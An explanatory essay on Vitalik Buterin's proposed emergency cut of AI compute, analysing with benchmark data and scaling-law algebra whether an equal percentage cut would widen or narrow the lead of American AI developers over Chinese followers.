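# How a uniform compute cut would change the lead of frontier AI developers

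## The proposed compute cut and the question it raises

A uniform compute cut would reduce everyone's computing power for artificial intelligence, or "compute", by the same percentage. AI developers measure compute in arithmetic operations or in chips. In January 2025 Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, proposed that the world should be able to cut available compute by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years in an emergency, but nobody has yet built the means to do so.

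A cut that deep would slow every AI developer, but its effect on the gaps between them is much less obvious. A handful of American companies have the most capable models, and their Chinese rivals are some months behind. If the cut let the rivals catch up, the leading companies and their governments would have a reason to refuse it, and everybody might face a tighter race once compute was restored. If the lead stayed the same or grew, the reluctance would more likely come from those behind.

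### What Buterin proposed

In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) responded to a criticism of his philosophy of "d/acc" (decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration), which favours speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves and that spread power. Critics in the AI safety community told him this would be fine if there were half a century to spare, but that AI was perhaps three years from matching humans and another three from far surpassing them, so somebody would also have to slow down the dangerous technology. Buterin's first answer was legal liability for the harm AI does. He would support the compute cut if someone convinced him that liability was too weak.

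The cut is meant to buy time to prepare, and Buterin thinks a year of emergency effort could easily achieve as much as a hundred years of complacency. Until an emergency, the switch would go unused and place little burden on developers. One option is to fit industrial-scale AI hardware with a trusted chip that lets the machine run only if it receives three signatures each week, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. The same signatures would unlock every machine in the world, so the signatories would have no practical way to keep one data centre running while stopping the rest. Buterin wants this all-or-nothing property because legal shutdown orders tend to gain exemptions, especially for armed forces. He excludes consumer hardware because he doesn't want kill switches in laptops. He also calls the scheme a stopgap, because whatever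 a supercomputer can do now, a laptop can probably do in five years.

If limits are necessary, he writes, it seems better "to limit everyone on an equal footing". He contrasts this with export controls, which depend on trusting one's own side, and with Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to race to a decisive advantage and then force China to accept a limit on its machines.

There is a wrinkle in the numbers, though. Buterin's 90 to 99 percent describes the world's total. A switch that stops every machine with the special chip does not take 95 percent from each developer. It takes everything that runs on such machines, and what survives is whatever hardware lacks the chip. To take an equal share from each developer, the three bodies could sign for only one week in ten, which is a 90 percent cut, or one week in a hundred, which over two years comes to about a single week of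 computing. Buterin does not go into this. The equal percentage is therefore a simplification of his proposal, a reasonable one given what he says about equal footing, and a real cut might miss it. (It also differs from a fixed ceiling, which would allow everyone the same absolute amount.)

Buterin returned to the idea in December 2025, when US Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to the building of large AI data centres. According to Basu, in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*, he replied that policymakers and engineers should instead prepare a "pause button" that could remove 90 to 99 percent of computing power if the risks became acute. Another X user objected to Sanders that any American slowdown would make the US lose its lead in a "new cold war" with China. The Cryptopolitan report *Ethereum co-founder dismisses China’s artificial superintelligence goal* says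 Buterin responded that claims of China's determination to race to superintelligence are "often overstated". His response addresses China's intentions, but a more direct answer is that a uniform cut would stop China's chips as well.

In November 2026 Francis (2026), in *Crypto Bubble Check*, reported that Buterin now backed slowing the data-centre race. Later that month Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, addressed the value of a lead itself by attacking "Plan C", a strategy that the essayist Scott Alexander wants to keep open. Under Plan C the most safety-minded companies get as far ahead as they can, pause together when they are close to dangerous AI, use their lead time to make it safe, and release it just before rivals catch up. Buterin regards this as functionally the same as openly nationalist racing, only in a gentler tone. Alexander replied, in a passage quoted by Pace (2026)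 in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the safety-minded companies. The two men are therefore closer on the ideal than the exchange suggests, and much of their disagreement is about what to do if no such agreement is reached.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends another approach, in which one company pauses alone and resumes training if the others do not follow. While the others keep training, that company loses some of its lead. A uniform cut is supposed to prevent this loss. Whether it would depends on where capability comes from.

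### How compute turns into a capable model

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its parameters. During training, computers feed the model text, code and other data, measure how far its predictions are off, and adjust the parameters slightly, over and over. For language models a common rule of thumb is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × pieces of text

where a piece is a word or part of one. With 90 percent less compute, a developer who shrinks both factors equally gets a model about a third the size, trained on about a third as much text. The developer could also keep the original plan and wait. But a training run that used to take three months would then take thirty, which is longer than the cut.

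Models also improve through algorithmic progress, in which researchers find better methods and prepare better data so that the same compute yields a more capable model. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a chosen date. If methods have become three times as efficient since January, 100 chips now do the work of 300 chips in January. Some methods are scale-dependent improvements, whose benefit grows with the amount of compute, so a developer that drops to a hundredth of its former compute may find that they hardly help any more. Buterin makes a related point when he writes that quality depends heavily on compute, especially in the early versions of a new paradigm.

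Developers also use their chips for much besides final training runs. Researchers rarely know beforehand which ideas will work, so they train many smaller trial models, and plenty of these trials fail. Chips are also needed for inference, which means running a model after it has been trained. Companies use inference to answer customers and to have models do internal work, such as writing code or producing material for the next round of training. Buterin noted as early as January 2025 that costs were moving from training to inference with models like OpenAI's o1, which reason at length before they answer.

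Two developers that each lose 95 percent of their compute could end up with very different cuts to their research, because each decides how to spend what remains. A company that keeps serving its customers may have almost nothing left for experiments. One that turns its customers away keeps its research going for a while but loses the income that pays for it.

### Who leads and who follows

A leader is a developer or state with the most capable models, and a follower is one whose best models are weaker. In November 2026 the leaders were American. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) listed the newest releases as Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol from OpenAI, and Hydrogen and Neon from Google. Astra matched Fable on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, and trailed it by three points on an index from another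 evaluator, Artificial Analysis. There may therefore be hardly any lead to preserve at the very top, and the gap between this group and the developers behind it is more interesting.

Most of the followers that people worry about are Chinese. DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Kimi, Z.ai and MiniMax are working around limits on compute and data, according to the notes to a May 2026 interview with the researcher Nathan Lambert, listed on the podcast directory Brapodd (2026). Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are an important part of China's AI strategy. A follower that publishes its parameters helps every other follower, and nobody can recall the copies once people have downloaded them.

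The question involves states partly through their companies. The Cryptopolitan report cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which put American private investment in AI at $109 billion, nearly twelve times China's. Chinese technology leaders have complained of a "severe problem" with hardware shortages under American export controls. Governments also have powers that companies lack, such as commandeering chips, keeping research secret and exempting their own armed forces, which is why Buterin considers a switch without exceptions so important.

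The lead is the distance between leader and follower, and it can be measured in months, in points on an index, or as a ratio of compute. A slowdown can affect these measures differently. If everyone's progress slows to a tenth of its former pace, a gap of ten index points stays the same size but takes ten times as long to cross, so the lead in months grows tenfold.

### Two expectations about the gap

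The simplest expectation is that equal cuts leave every ratio alone. Suppose a leader has 100,000 chips and a follower 20,000. A 95 percent cut leaves them with 5,000 and 1,000, and the leader still has five chips to the follower's one. It can still run five experiments for each of the follower's. In symbols, write C for each side's physical compute and A for the multiplier it gets from its methods. The lead in effective compute is then

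(A of leader × C of leader) ÷ (A of follower × C of follower)

and multiplying both C's by 0.05 changes nothing, because the factor cancels. Everyone moves more slowly, in the same order and at the same relative distances.

The algebra is right but covers only the C's, and people who expect the gap to close are thinking about the A's. They argue that competitors can copy a leader who stands still. Methods pass from one developer to another through published papers, staff who change jobs, open models and guesswork. Economists call this spillover, and much of it needs few chips or none. An engineer who moves to a competitor, for example, brings the same knowledge whether or not the data centres are running. The cut would therefore slow the leader's search for new methods more than it would slow the spread of old ones.

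Suppose the leader in the example also has methods twice as good as the follower's, so its lead in effective compute is ten to one. If the follower learns all of those methods during the cut, and the leader finds nothing new, the lead falls to five to one. It falls no further, because copying methods doesn't give the follower more chips.

Distillation might narrow the gap further. An open letter on open models, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, defines it as "using one model's outputs to help train or improve another". A follower who distils a leader's model benefits from compute that the leader used before the cut. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, by the computer scientist Yoav Artzi, concludes that if the claims about distillation are true, open models largely depend on the closed companies' spending.

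Buterin would see it as a benefit if the gap closed during the cut. He has sympathy for open-weight laboratories in China and elsewhere, and finds the label "distillation attackers" hard to take seriously. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*, he also argues that public weights could reduce the advantage of closed laboratories, which he considers a point in favour of public weights. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would see the gap closing as a serious harm. He has warned of authoritarian governments building more powerful models than America's, and Anthropic did not sign the letter that Willison quotes.

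Copying also takes compute, which is easy to overlook when arguing that the gap would close. A follower has to test a borrowed method before relying on it. Distilling a model requires a great many of its answers, and a leader with a twentieth of its chips might serve far fewer outsiders, or none. Leaders could also publish less and guard their staff more closely.

The disagreement depends on facts that people could, in principle, find out. One is how much of today's lead comes from compute and how much from methods and data, since copying methods can erase only the part that methods account for. Another is how long a method stays secret. During a two-year cut, followers would get a method that leaks in six months but not one that takes three years to leak. Just as important is how quickly a leader can keep making discoveries with a tenth or a hundredth of its compute, which depends on whether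 good ideas come mainly from thought and small trials or need large experiments. Access to the leaders' models and to open models also matters. All of this assumes that each side loses the same share of its compute, which would not be true if one side hid chips or had a military exemption.

The hardware would still be there when the signatures resumed. A compute overhang is compute that is available but unused for training, so that capability can jump once its use is allowed. After a cut of 90 to 99 percent, the overhang would be enormous. The leader and the follower would get their chips back on the same day, and each would have whatever methods it had learned or copied in the meantime.

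## How to measure the lead before the cut

When the Chinese company Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, some people said China had caught up with the United States, and others said it was still most of a year behind. Both groups relied on real test scores, and much of their disagreement came from what they had chosen to measure. Anyone judging the effect of a compute cut would also have to choose what to measure.

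### Months, points and compute

A lag in months is usually the time since the leaders first had a model as good as the follower's current best. A forward-looking lag is a forecast of how long the follower will take to match the leaders' current best.

The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated both for Kimi K3 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* No American model had exactly the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, because companies release models weeks or months apart. Kimi K3 scored between OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. Counting back from 16 July gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Trend lines through each country's best models give 6.1 months. If the Chinese trend holds, a Chinese model should match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after Mythos Preview came out, give or take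 about three months.

Index points need more machinery. The Epoch index assumes that each model has a single underlying capability and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The expected score is roughly

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

so a model whose capability equals the difficulty gets half marks, and a steep slope means that scores rise quickly around that point. A single statistical fit then finds the values that best explain all the known results. Hard benchmarks count as hard without anybody setting weights by hand, and a model need not have taken every test.

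The gap in points is then a subtraction. In Epoch AI's scores from May 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro has 159.4, and Kimi K2.6, which came out three days earlier, has 151.6. That is a gap of nearly eight points. The first American model above 151.6 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, so the backward lag was about five months. The uncertainty is large, though: the interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159 and the one for GPT-5.5 Pro from 156 to 167. (Some of that error is probably common to both models, since one fit produces all the scores.)

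Converting a lead from points to months requires an estimate of how fast models gain points. scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's models gain about 25 points a year and OpenAI's about 14. Eight points is about four months of progress at Anthropic's rate and nearly seven at OpenAI's. Both rates would drop during a cut, so these conversions apply only before it.

The simplest compute ratio compares two training runs, but it is a weak guide to which model is more capable. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, a figure it labels speculative, and that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴, about one-eleventh as many. xAI's Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶, some 86 times as many as Kimi K2.5, yet it scores slightly lower than Kimi K2.5. Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, and Kimi K2.5 came out half a year later, when methods were better.

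For a cut, the ratio between total compute budgets is more useful, because the cut would affect everything a company does with its chips. Most compute spending at AI laboratories goes to experiments, which a count of final training runs leaves out. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more.

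The ten-to-one ratio leaves out Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, and a dollar may buy different amounts of computing in China and America, so it isn't the overall ratio between the two countries. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the overall ratio has stayed about the same over the years, which would explain why the capability gap has too. The gap could widen over the next two or three years, as American companies open enormous data centres while export controls hold back their Chinese rivals. If it does, the size of the lead before the cut will depend on when the cut happens.

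### Where the gap stood in 2026

The longest record comes from Epoch AI, which found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. The gap ranged from four to fourteen months.

Later estimates fall on both sides of it. In May 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI later judged GLM-5.2, a Z.ai model from June, to be similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a gap of six months. Kimi K3, from July, was about five months behind. These figures are weak evidence that the gap was closing fast, because they describe three different companies' models and the last comes from a different index. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models may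 end up as much as nine months behind because of export controls, immature domestic chips and a crackdown on distillation.

Another common comparison is between open-weight models and closed ones, whose parameters stay private. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months and eight index points since January 2026, up slightly from three months in October 2025. A Mozilla report also found a four-month lag for Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Epoch AI's four-month and seven-month averages cover different periods and partly different models, since some Chinese models are closed and some open ones are American, so they do not contradict each other.

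News reports often give the gap as a percentage of performance. According to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Chinese models were 6 percent behind in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3 percent. These percentages are hard to use for a compute cut because a 3 percent shortfall could take a week or a year to make up, depending on how difficult the remaining questions are.

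Governments care especially about cyberattacks, and several groups separately measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested models on 70 short hacking and security tasks and on simulated computer networks. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from almost seven months earlier on the networks. Through most of 2025, the institute had found a lag of six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3 on Epoch's own cyber index, as of 16 October 2026. It also gives a lag of about seven months on a September test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, so lags of this size aren't limited to hacking.

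### Kimi K3 and the cyber tests

Kimi K3 looked very close to the American models on general and coding benchmarks. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which produces the visible part of websites. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 found a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months. Agent tasks and short coding problems, which are among Kimi K3's strengths, make up 58 percent of that index.

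A week after the announcement, the British and American government institutes published a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which showed a much larger gap. One part used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. The most severe outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The most capable models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 didn't achieve it on any.

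The other part was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, and the best American models got to step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the strongest models finished it in six or seven. Kimi K3 was also clearly better than GLM-5.2, which averaged 11 steps.

Kimi K3 had moved well past the previous best open model but was still far behind the leaders, partly because the frontier had jumped. UK AISI counts Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, among the largest advances in cyber capability since its testing began. The number of completed attacks reflects the size of such a jump, but a backward lag in months does not. If a follower's model in July is as good as the leaders' models were in February, it is five months behind whether April brought a small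 improvement or a huge one. The Decoder, a technology news site, also raised distillation as a possible reason for the uneven results.

The institutes called the results preliminary, and they ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot was hosting Kimi K3. Their estimate of its overall cyber capability comes from ExploitBench alone. They switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capability, and the simulated network had no defenders. Even with these limits, the difference between zero and twenty does not look accidental.

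### Unreleased models and tuned scores

Public scores leave out models that companies have built but not yet released. These models matter because a company would keep them after a compute cut. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company launched it. Fable 5, which has about the same estimated score, came out in June, fifteen weeks after employees first had access to Mythos Preview. A lag based on release dates misses those weeks. scaling01 thinks that more thorough safety testing by American laboratories could hide about another month. Chinese companies presumably have unreleased models too, but they would have to hold them back for as long to cancel out the American delay.

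Followers may also tune their models for the tests that people look at. Moonshot published Kimi K3's results on 35 benchmarks that it chose itself. Of these, 24 tested vision or agent work, and none tested cyber skills or very long documents. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35, and Fable 5 on 12. But on Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, it trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Epoch AI warns that distilled models in particular may do well on a specific set of benchmarks and worse in general, so a gap like this needn't involve cheating.

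Both effects make the lead look smaller than it is. However, UK AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. That would make the lead look larger than it is.

Capability scores also leave out price. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. These prices may not reflect the compute used, since companies set prices for many reasons. If they did, the DeepSeek model would be far more useful per chip, which would matter a lot when chips were scarce. However, scaling01 argues that Chinese models generally get less out of each reasoning token.

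### How the choice of scale can decide the answer

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025), a paper from MIT, shows that the gap between the same models can close on one reasonable measure and not on another. It compares a leader whose spending on training grows about 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" developer whose budget never grows. Each year, cheaper hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as much computing per dollar, and better algorithms multiply their effective compute by 2.8. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year and the leader's about 14-fold.

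Their measure is loss, which is how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Loss falls with effective compute C according to

loss = A × C^(−α) + L₀

where A is a constant, L₀ is a floor that no model can get below, and α is about 0.155. With so small an exponent, each further improvement costs far more compute than the one before. If both developers start with compute C₀, the gap after t years is

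gap = A × (3.9^t × C₀)^(−α) − A × (14^t × C₀)^(−α)

The gap in loss starts at zero, peaks a little over three years later and then shrinks, because both terms approach zero. After ten years the leader spends more than 300,000 times as much as the meek developer, and the gap is less than half its peak. A cut would interrupt the growth in compute that the formula assumes. Gundlach and his colleagues are unsure whether the pattern holds for models that learn by trial and error or from their own output, and they note that in a contest between adversaries a tiny difference in loss might decide who wins.

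A second MIT paper asks which other measures behave like loss. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, take two developers whose effective compute grows by factors of a and b a year, with b larger, and write P(C) for the performance that compute C produces. The gap closes in the long run if

P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0

for every choice of a and b above 1. Any score with a ceiling meets this condition, since both developers end up pressed against the same ceiling. A score without a ceiling meets it only if it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute:

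P(C) ÷ log log C → 0

The proof also needs the score to behave smoothly for large C. The double logarithm appears because C grows exponentially. Taking one logarithm turns b^t into t × log b, so the two developers' values grow in a fixed ratio. Taking a second logarithm turns that ratio into a fixed difference. A measure that grows as fast as log log C therefore keeps a constant gap. Very few measures grow that slowly, so for most measures without a ceiling the gap persists or widens.

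Benchmark accuracy is a measure with a ceiling, while the length of task a model can complete has none. Suppose a task consists of many steps, the model fails each step with probability ε, and a single failure ruins the task. The longest task it can complete half the time then has about 0.69 ÷ ε steps. A leader that fails 0.1 percent of steps can do tasks of 693 steps, and a follower that fails 1 percent can do 69. If both cut their failure rates tenfold, the difference in accuracy per step shrinks from 0.9 percentage points to 0.09, while the difference in task length grows from 624 steps to more than 6,200. An engineer who checks the model's work every few steps would conclude that the follower had nearly caught up, while one who wants to leave the model unattended for a week would conclude that it had fallen further behind.

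The Epoch Capabilities Index has no ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues note that capability scores of this type rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. A gap in index points would therefore persist even when a gap in percentage scores would close.

A backward lag in months avoids this problem. Rescaling a score doesn't change which of two models is better, so it can't change the date when the leaders first matched the follower. In the scenario with the meek developer, its effective compute after ten years equals the leader's after a little over five, so it is almost five years behind. It falls further behind every year, even as the gap in loss shrinks. The lag still depends on which tests go into the score, which is why Kimi K3 could be about one and a half months behind on one index and about five on another.

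These results concern the long run, but a compute cut would last one or two years. Fogelson and colleagues stress that even a gap that eventually closes may grow first, so we should not expect a follower to catch up during the cut just because a benchmark has a ceiling. The choice of measure also depends on the concern. If the concern is that a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the important date is when a follower's model can do it, and the leader's further progress makes little difference to that danger. When attackers and defenders compete, the size of the leader's advantage also matters.

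### The figures to write down

As a starting point, the lead is roughly seven months, eight index points and ten to one in compute, though these figures don't all describe the same pair of developers. The seven-month figure also doesn't account for unreleased models, for which an allowance of one to three months seems reasonable based on Mythos Preview.

| What is behind what | Gap | Period | Source |
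|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 | 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3 behind American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months | July 2026 | scaling01 |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones | 4 months, 8 index points | January to May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, cyber | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 | Epoch AI |
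| MiniMax and Zhipu together behind Anthropic, compute spending | more than 10 to 1 | 2025 | Epoch AI |

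## What an equal percentage cut does if nobody copies

Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute for a training run and the follower has 10, a ten-to-one ratio. A 90 percent cut leaves them with 10 units and 1. If neither learns anything from the other and both improve their methods at the same rate, the leader's effective compute stays at ten times the follower's, because the cut reduces both sides' compute by the same proportion. Assuming equal rates of improvement favors the follower, since a developer with ten times as many chips can try more ideas.

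A constant ratio doesn't settle how far apart the models are, though, because capability does not rise in proportion to compute.

### The gap between newly trained models

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and write its roughly straight-line relation to the logarithm of training compute as

capability = k × log(compute) + b

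Here k is the gain from scaling up, and b is the quality of the methods and data. Compute's contribution to the gap is k × log(100) − k × log(10) before the cut and k × log(10) − k × log(1) after it. Both equal k × log(10). The cut doesn't change any difference in b either, so the gap in index points stays the same.

To estimate k, Ho and colleagues used three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes built from one recipe. Their average estimate was 0.168 using natural logarithms, so a tenfold difference in compute is worth about 0.39 of the paper's units. For comparison, the best models were gaining 0.55 units a year. The three estimates of k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, so the size of the gap is uncertain. It is more certain that the gap would stay constant, because after a cut developers would train models of sizes that people have already trained and tested.

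Loss gives a different answer. Under the power law described earlier, the gap between the two developers is

before: A × (10^(−α) − 100^(−α))

after: A × (1^(−α) − 10^(−α))

The gap after the cut is 10^α times the gap before it. If α is 0.154, the value from a widely used 2022 scaling study, the gap widens by 43 percent. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured 0.093 on their own small models, which used different data and a different way of splitting text into pieces. At that value, the gap would widen by 24 percent. The gap widens because compute has diminishing returns. At the higher exponent, a developer needs about 90 times the compute to halve its loss, so the curve of loss against compute is nearly flat for large budgets and steeper for small ones. A cut moves both developers back towards the steep part, and the follower ends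 up at a steeper point than the leader.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants the industry to compare developers by this measure, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). If it did, an equal percentage cut would appear to favor the leaders, even though the ratio of compute hadn't changed.

An equal percentage cut narrows the gap in task length, measured in hours. Fogelson and colleagues reason that a model's error rate falls roughly in proportion to its loss. Since task length is inversely proportional to the error rate, it grows as C^α. If the leader's model could handle 10-hour tasks and the follower's could handle 7-hour tasks before the cut, the models they trained afterward would handle tasks of 7 hours and 4.9 hours, respectively. The difference would shrink from 3 hours to 2.1, but the follower's tasks would still be 70 percent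 as long as the leader's.

### Why the same gap lasts longer

To match the model that the leader can train today, the follower has to multiply its effective compute by ten. If that compute grows g-fold a year, the wait is

months = 12 × log(10) ÷ log(g)

Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, for combined growth of twelvefold a year. The follower reaches the leader's present level in 11 months, but the leader has advanced further by then. If a cut stops compute from growing, only the threefold growth from methods remains, and the follower takes 25 months to reach that level.

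The figures below assume a 90 percent cut that fixes each developer's compute at a tenth of its old level. If developers could instead use a tenth of whatever chips they owned, and kept buying more, their usable compute would return to its old level. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to estimates that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. At that rate, a tenth of the stock would equal the old total after 23 months.

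The twelvefold and threefold rates also need updating, mainly because estimates of progress in methods have risen. Three times a year is still a common figure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reached it indirectly, from the falling price of getting a given benchmark score out of open models, after dividing out cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with two other estimates, one of them a guess of fourfold by Dario Amodei, and finds that all three have the compute requirement halving every six to eight months. But Ho and colleagues got about sixfold from the capability index. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold once the later stages of training are included, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50. These waits combine each rate with 3.3-fold growth in compute before the cut and no growth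 during it:

| Yearly gain from methods | Wait before the cut | Wait during the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 15 months | 40 months |
| 3-fold | 12 months | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 9 months | 15 months |
| 10-fold | 8 months | 12 months |
| 50-fold | 5 months | 7 months |

The sixfold and tenfold rows fit the evidence best. In those rows, the lead is eight or nine months before the cut and twelve to fifteen months during it. The figure before the cut is close to the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed. The cut lengthens the lead in months by around half to two-thirds, less than the jump from 11 to 25 suggests. A halt in compute growth matters less when methods improve faster.

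The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher estimate still, finding that the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls 16- to 60-fold a year. That would shorten the wait during a cut to between seven and ten months. However, the estimate tracks the models that reach each level with the least compute, and a developer who reaches a level late can learn from those who got there first. The estimate therefore fits a world with copying better than the base case, in which nobody copies.

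The pace may also have changed during 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted trend lines to figures OpenAI published for its own models. The logarithm of perplexity, which is the same as loss, fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A gap of 0.05 in loss would take 27 months to cross at the old pace and four months at the new one. If better methods alone explain the change, all the waits in the table are too long.

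The forum writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, has a less dramatic explanation for the fast stretch. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and use compute that was already available. If gw is right, the fast stretch came partly from this backlog, and a company whose chips had just been cut couldn't repeat it.

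### The best existing models stay

A cut takes away chips but leaves trained parameters on disk. The leader still has its last model, made with 100 units, though the remaining chips can run it for fewer users. A new model trained from scratch gets only 10 units. It will be no better than the old one until methods have improved tenfold, which takes 25 months at threefold a year, 15 at sixfold and 12 at tenfold. The best model in the world therefore does not change for a while. After a 99 percent cut, methods have to improve a hundredfold, which takes twice as long.

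The follower is stuck for as long as the leader, since its old model had 10 units and its new one gets 1. To match the leader's existing model, rather than the weaker one the leader could now train, the follower needs a hundredfold improvement in methods. That takes 50 months if methods improve threefold a year, 31 months at sixfold and 24 months at tenfold. So a follower that trains from scratch and learns nothing from anyone would barely reach the old frontier by the end of a two-year cut, even at the fastest of these rates.

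During such a standstill, the backward lag in months grows even though the gap in index points stays the same. If a follower was seven months behind when the cut began and nobody releases anything better for a year, it will then be nineteen months behind, because the leaders will have reached its level nineteen months earlier.

The standstill would probably be less complete than this, because developers could work around it, for example by training for longer. The largest training runs last three to four months by outside estimates, according to gw, so a developer could stretch a run to a year and get about three times the compute from the same chips. But a long run ties up the chips while methods improve. If a developer can't change its methods during a run, it gets past its old model soonest with a run that lasts one year divided by the natural logarithm of the yearly gain from methods.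 If methods improve threefold a year, that run lasts about 11 months and starts about 13 months into the cut. The new model arrives after 24 months instead of 29 (25 months of waiting plus a run of ordinary length). If methods improve tenfold a year, the best run lasts only five months and saves less than a month.

Moving chips from experiments to the final run would help much more. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, with similar ratios for Chinese companies. A 90 percent cut would therefore leave OpenAI with as much research compute as it had been using for those runs. If it stopped all experiments, it could immediately train a model as large as its last one, using any better methods it had found since. A company could probably do this only once, because it would run out of new methods. After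 a 99 percent cut, stopping all experiments would leave it with only a tenth of the compute needed for a run of that size.

Developers can also keep training the models they have. After pretraining, a model goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and training strengthens whatever worked. Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't reflect this stage at all. The gains can be large. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. If that is right, another advance of that size would fully offset a 90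 percent cut.

A second such advance would be harder to get during a cut than the first was. Reinforcement learning takes chips too, and reasoning models need substantially more compute to run, while inference capacity would have fallen by the same 90 percent. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the reinforcement learning for its MAI-Thinking-1 model to produce "sustained log-linear climbs" over many thousands of steps. In a log-linear climb, each further gain of the same size takes several times as much training as the last. The early gains therefore take relatively little training, and a company that has already done a lot of reinforcement learning has fewer of them left.

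The gains also may not be general. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time companies scaled up reinforcement learning and inference. The exception was WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no access to outside tools. One possible explanation is that developers had not been training for that setting.

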